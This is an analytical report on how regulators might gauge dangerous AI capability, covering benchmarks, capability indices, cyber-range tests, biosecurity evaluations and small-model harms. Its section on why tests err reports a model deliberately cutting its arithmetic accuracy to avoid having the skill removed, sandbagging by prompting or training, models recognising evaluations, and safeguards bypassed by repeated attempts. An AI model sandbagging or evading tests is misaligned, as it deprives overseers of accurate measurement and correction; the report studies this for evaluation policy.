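Benchmarks stop distinguishing models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with an index of 164 should score about 98.0% on ARC-AGI and one with 166 about 98.7%, a gap that a few flawed questions could hide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which models explore unfamiliar game-like environments.

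The usual remedy is to keep adding harder tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. An index can accommodate such changes because old and new tests can be linked through models evaluated on both. But placing a new test accurately on the scale takes time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

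*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models precisely, but only within a narrow range of ability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broader range, but there are fewer at each level, so the results are noisier. This trade-off affects comparisons between sparse models of very different sizes, especially since Epoch AI prioritizes testing the most capable models. One of its staff describes coverage of smaller models as "spottier" in a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

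A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the model memorised the questions and answers from the internet during training, or if its developer deliberately trained it on similar problems. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do the latter more aggressively. If so, the index would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. Regulators could keep some questions secret and compare a model's scores on the secret and public ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch those who did.

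Developers often publish scores without saying how they ran the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that many of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and choosing among eight answers. A model tested once without examples would look worse even if it were equally able. They therefore specify the procedure for each question-and-answer test. The model reasons step by step without examples, with a fixed randomness setting, and its score on most of the tests is the average of three runs. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. To limit that bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards.

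Even a fully described test can give very different results with different software around the model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for GPT-6.2 Astra verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard result is fairer for comparing models because they all work under the same conditions, but the adapted result better indicates what a skilled user can get from the model, which matters more for judging danger.

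A standard setup can also handicap one model far more than others. In the tests by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, almost 4.5 points below DeepSeek-V3, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. R1 has the same total and active parameters as V3, and DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model further to reason at length. R1's score reflects the limit on its output and is almost useless as a measure of its ability.

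If a high score brings legal duties, developers also have a reason to seek a low one. A developer could train its model to fail certain tests, or run agent tests with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect many developers to avoid this for fear of looking weak to customers. If a regulator got a much better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. The regulator would need access to the model and the skill to test it well.

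### Best and reliable performance

Most benchmarks measure a model's average accuracy, which can hide unreliable performance on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question several times.

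The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting a question right at least once in several tries and getting it right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Problems with seeing images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

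These figures exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong. They do show that a model can have a high average score and still be inconsistent frequently. The consistent score matters more to someone who wants to automate a process. When the concern is misuse, a model that succeeds once in several tries may be dangerous if the user can recognise the successful attempt.

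High index scores also do not guarantee good results on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

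## Which indicators track dangerous capability

A regulator needs an indicator that is higher for models that can do more harm. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide the most direct evidence because they test whether a model can perform a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a network. Scores on general indices tend to rise with the capabilities these evaluations measure, but a dangerous capability can increase sharply while an index score barely changes. Parameter counts track dangerous capabilities less closely, and developers of closed models rarely publish them. Specialised biological models can be dangerous without being large or having a score on any general index.

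### A jump in cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

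AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and switched off their safeguards.

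Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may not be perfectly reliable, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance.

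The two Astra models differ in run time and cost rather than success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test that recorded only success or failure would not have shown this improvement, which matters because an attacker can attempt more attacks when each one costs less.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for caution. The range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

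AISI considers the outcome consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

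### How much the general indices moved

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on AISI's range, two general indices, two tests of practical computer work and three groups of cyber tasks. The cyber tasks come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, an outside security firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) published one of the indices and both tests of computer work.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
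|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs solved | 0% | 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 40% | 59% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72% | 68% |
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

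Both indices put GPT-6 Astra ahead, but neither gain was large enough to suggest that the model would go from no successes to complete success. Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 4-point difference in Lee's comparison corresponds to about a 1.7-fold increase. Terminal-Bench gave a clearer signal, perhaps because its tasks also require many actions on a computer, but DeepSWE moved in the wrong direction.

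OpenAI published neither total nor active parameters for any of the three models, so outsiders could not have used parameter counts as a warning. Prices were not a consistent warning either. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have suggested a larger model. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% below GPT-6 Astra's price, although the newer model is better at hacking.

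A small gain in general ability can produce a sudden jump in danger because an attack consists of many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model cannot retry any step it fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in about 72%. Real models can retry, so these figures only illustrate how a slight improvement at each step can greatly improve performance on the whole task.

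Tests of single skills can miss such a jump for the same reason. Both models were already good at many of Irregular's single-skill tasks, which left little room for improvement. But Irregular saw a sharp increase on longer scenarios, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems.

Irregular also reported that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but AISI later saw it take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two groups used different targets, and a configuration error made AISI's network easier to attack than planned. Competent evaluations can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model, and a rule that depends on the word "hardened" would need to define it.

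General indices still help identify which models to test next. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers neither GPT-6.2 Sol nor Claude Fable 5.1. If general ability is a good guide, both could be close to solving Zero Energy. AISI expects to test other developers' models.

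### Size and cyber ability in open-weight models

For open-weight models, we can compare cyber ability with published parameter counts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* evaluates GLM-5.2, with 753 billion total parameters, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate cyber tasks and also ran it on The Last Ones.

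| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 753 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Closed model with similar results on separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Result on The Last Ones | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Estimated cost of one range run | $46 | $1.19 |

The model with less than half the total parameters did better on both kinds of test. It was also about two months newer, so better training methods may account for some of its lead. Ranking sparse models by total parameters can therefore give the wrong order, even when the models were released within a few months of each other.

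The cyber results fit general ability better. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, the same as the average lag Epoch AI found for general ability. On the range tests, it matched closed models that were almost seven months older. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it used fewer ranges than separate tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-term planning.

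### Biology and retrained open models

Evaluators test for dangerous biological capability with written questions, simulated work and harmless organisms, because they cannot let a model carry out a dangerous task to see whether it succeeds. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests. In the first, the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model cannot have memorised unpublished results, but with so few of them, each one changes the share of correct predictions by almost 5 percentage points. The second measures whether a model can develop new methods in computational biology, and the third covers simulated laboratory work on benign organisms.

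Models passed human experts on written tests some time ago. In December 2025, after evaluating more than 30 models, AISI reported that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. These scores show that a model can give better advice than many experts, but not that a novice who followed the advice would succeed, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and equipment.

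Official testing of Chinese sparse models has focused on other subjects. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated several DeepSeek models, mainly on general performance, cyber security and resistance to misuse. When testers used a common technique for overriding safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These rates measure how often a model complies rather than how capable it is. Parameter counts cannot indicate compliance, because safety training changes it without changing the count.

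In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI measured dangerous biological capability in gpt-oss, a family of sparse open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, so the researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cyber attack. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. For cyber attack, they trained it on practice hacking challenges.

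Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both domains. OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. On most of the biology tests, existing open models came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b without such training, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what was already available.

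gpt-oss-120b has about a sixth of R1-0528's total parameters and a ninth of Kimi K2's, and about a seventh of R1-0528's active parameters. A rule based on either count would have treated it as far less dangerous in biology than models it roughly equalled. Size may still matter, because the larger models might have improved just as much with the same training. The results also depend on the tools and training methods of 2025, and an attacker with better ones might get more capability from the same weights.

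### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than text. The Arc Institute released one of these, Evo 2, in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Evo 2 cannot answer questions in English, so it has no score on MMLU, GPQA Diamond or any index built from such tests.

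These models can be strong in their own field despite low general ability. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and sixteen of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. One of the models they used has only 7 billion parameters. A language model of that size would attract no attention from regulators.

For a genome model such as Evo 2, the training data are a better sign of danger than size. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for causing harm. A second model with the same size and training compute could be trained on those genomes, and the two would look identical on every general indicator. Someone who downloads the parameters may also be able to restore some of the missing ability by further training, so a regulator would have to consider what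 data people can obtain as well as what the developer used.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, partly allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold. The government would have learned of such models through reporting, but only a review of their data and abilities could have separated the harmless ones from the rest.

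Specialised models usually require an expert user, which limits how many people could misuse them. General models may weaken that limit as they get better at operating scientific software. The danger then depends on the two models together, so testing each separately could underestimate it.

### How closely danger follows general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used principal component analysis to combine models' scores on common benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then compared the models' ranking on that measure with their ranking on each of many safety benchmarks. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop weapons, was among the benchmarks most strongly correlated with general capability, and more capable models answered more of its questions correctly.

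That result is now mainly of historical interest. WMDP has the same format as general exams such as MMLU, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The models of 2024 could also do little on their own, and knowing facts about computer security is quite different from breaking into a network.

According to The Decoder, AISI regards the hacking ability it first saw in Claude Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, scoring 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, which suggests that the ability did not depend on anything specific to Anthropic's training.

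Cyber ability and general ability have also grown at similar speeds. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. METR's latest doubling time for software and research tasks is 3.6 months. AISI calls its time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

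Similar growth in two abilities is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated across models from different years, even if neither helps with the other. Comparing models released at about the same time is more useful, since those are the models a regulator has to choose between. The few comparisons of this kind show a looser connection. For example, GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at a long attack but slightly worse on DeepSWE.

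### Harms that need little compute

Some harms do not require a model near the top of a capability index. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined what people could do with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. That limit does not specify total or active parameters, so a sparse model such as Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion total and 12 billion active, is above it by total count but below it by active count.

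Puri first measured how quickly small models had improved, using scores for more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard. Each score was the average of six benchmarks, and the highest was 52%. The model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have trained their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. The data appear to date from about May 2025, so small models have probably improved since then.

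The second part of the study estimated the computing power that harmful campaigns would need. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, divided each into the text, sound and pictures it required, and measured the computation on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten second-hand V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

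Such a campaign involves little text by the standards of AI computing. One of Puri's cases, a network of automated accounts active around the Brexit referendum, produced roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens a post, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write them. An H100 could do that in about 30 seconds at its peak 16-bit speed, so no plausible limit on compute could prevent it.

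Puri also measured legitimate uses, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls. Each required more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. Government compute thresholds low enough to cover the campaigns would therefore also cover these ordinary research and business uses.

The main uncertainty is whether small models do these things well enough to cause serious harm. Puri cites experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and in which people recognised faked images only slightly more often than chance. But persuading a volunteer in an experiment is easier than changing an election, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that small models are good enough for every campaign in the study. For these harms, a model's ability may also matter less than whether people can recognise fakes and banks can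 stop fraudulent payments.

### Why direct tests also err

A dangerous-capability evaluation can underestimate a model if the testers do too little to draw out its ability. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models in its comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Too small a token budget can have the same effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times AISI's limit for each attempt at its separate cyber tasks. Testers who stopped a Zero Energy run at that limit would probably have recorded a failure.

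Models can also deliberately do badly on tests. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that developers could prompt or train a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge while its general scores barely changed. Also in 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document stating that high arithmetic scores would lead to its arithmetic skills being removed. The model's arithmetic accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, although nobody had asked it to fail.

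Deliberate failure is more likely to go unnoticed if a model can recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. A general index provides a partial check, because testers should look for a cause if a model has high general scores but unusually low scores on dangerous tasks. The cause may be harmless, such as the developer removing hazardous material from the training data.

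Safeguards can also hide ability. When a model refuses dangerous requests, an evaluation measures its refusals rather than its ability, so AISI tests models with the developers' cyber safeguards disabled to find out the most they can do. The results overstate what an ordinary user can get from a closed model, but they are realistic for open-weight models, because people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Closed models' safeguards are not secure either, since AISI could override those of every model covered by its December 2025 report.

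Tests can also overestimate ability. The attacks on Zero Energy faced no active defenders, and old benchmarks may use software flaws that a model has already read about. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* The lower score better indicates how well the model can attack software that its owners keep up to date.

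### Choosing which models to test

Thorough evaluations take a lot of work, and Zero Energy alone took five months to build, so regulators need an easier way to choose which models to examine. Some argue that general indicators are enough for this, because an index used as a first filter, like a compute threshold, only has to place the dangerous models above the cut-off.

How well that works depends on the correlation and on where the regulator sets the cut-off. Suppose general ability and danger both follow bell curves, and we want to find the most dangerous tenth of models:

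| Correlation between general ability and danger | Models tested | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 20% by general ability | about 9% |
| 0.9 | Top 30% by general ability | about 2% |
| 0.7 | Top 20% by general ability | about 31% |

If an index correlates strongly with dangerous capability, a regulator can make up for its imperfections by testing more models. This is a reason to use general indices for cyber attack, where the models that AISI found most dangerous also ranked near the top. It is also a reason to set the cut-off well below the best current model, because a gain of only 4 points separated complete failure from complete success on Zero Energy.

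The opposing position is that general indicators miss narrow dangers, and lowering the cut-off does not solve this. Evo 2 has no general score, so no cut-off would include it. So many small models are good enough for fraud that a cut-off low enough to include them would select thousands. A developer can also train a model for one dangerous field without improving it elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announces a model that OpenAI trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and offers to security teams. A similar model from a less careful developer could have an ordinary general score.

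The second position is right about these cases, but they are a reason to add criteria rather than abandon general indices. Training on hazardous biological data, or specialised training in cyber attack, could each justify testing a model regardless of its size or score. A regulator could learn about such training from the developer before release, whereas an index would reveal it late or never. Open-weight models also need new tests when better tools or training methods appear, because people can then do more harm with the same published parameters.
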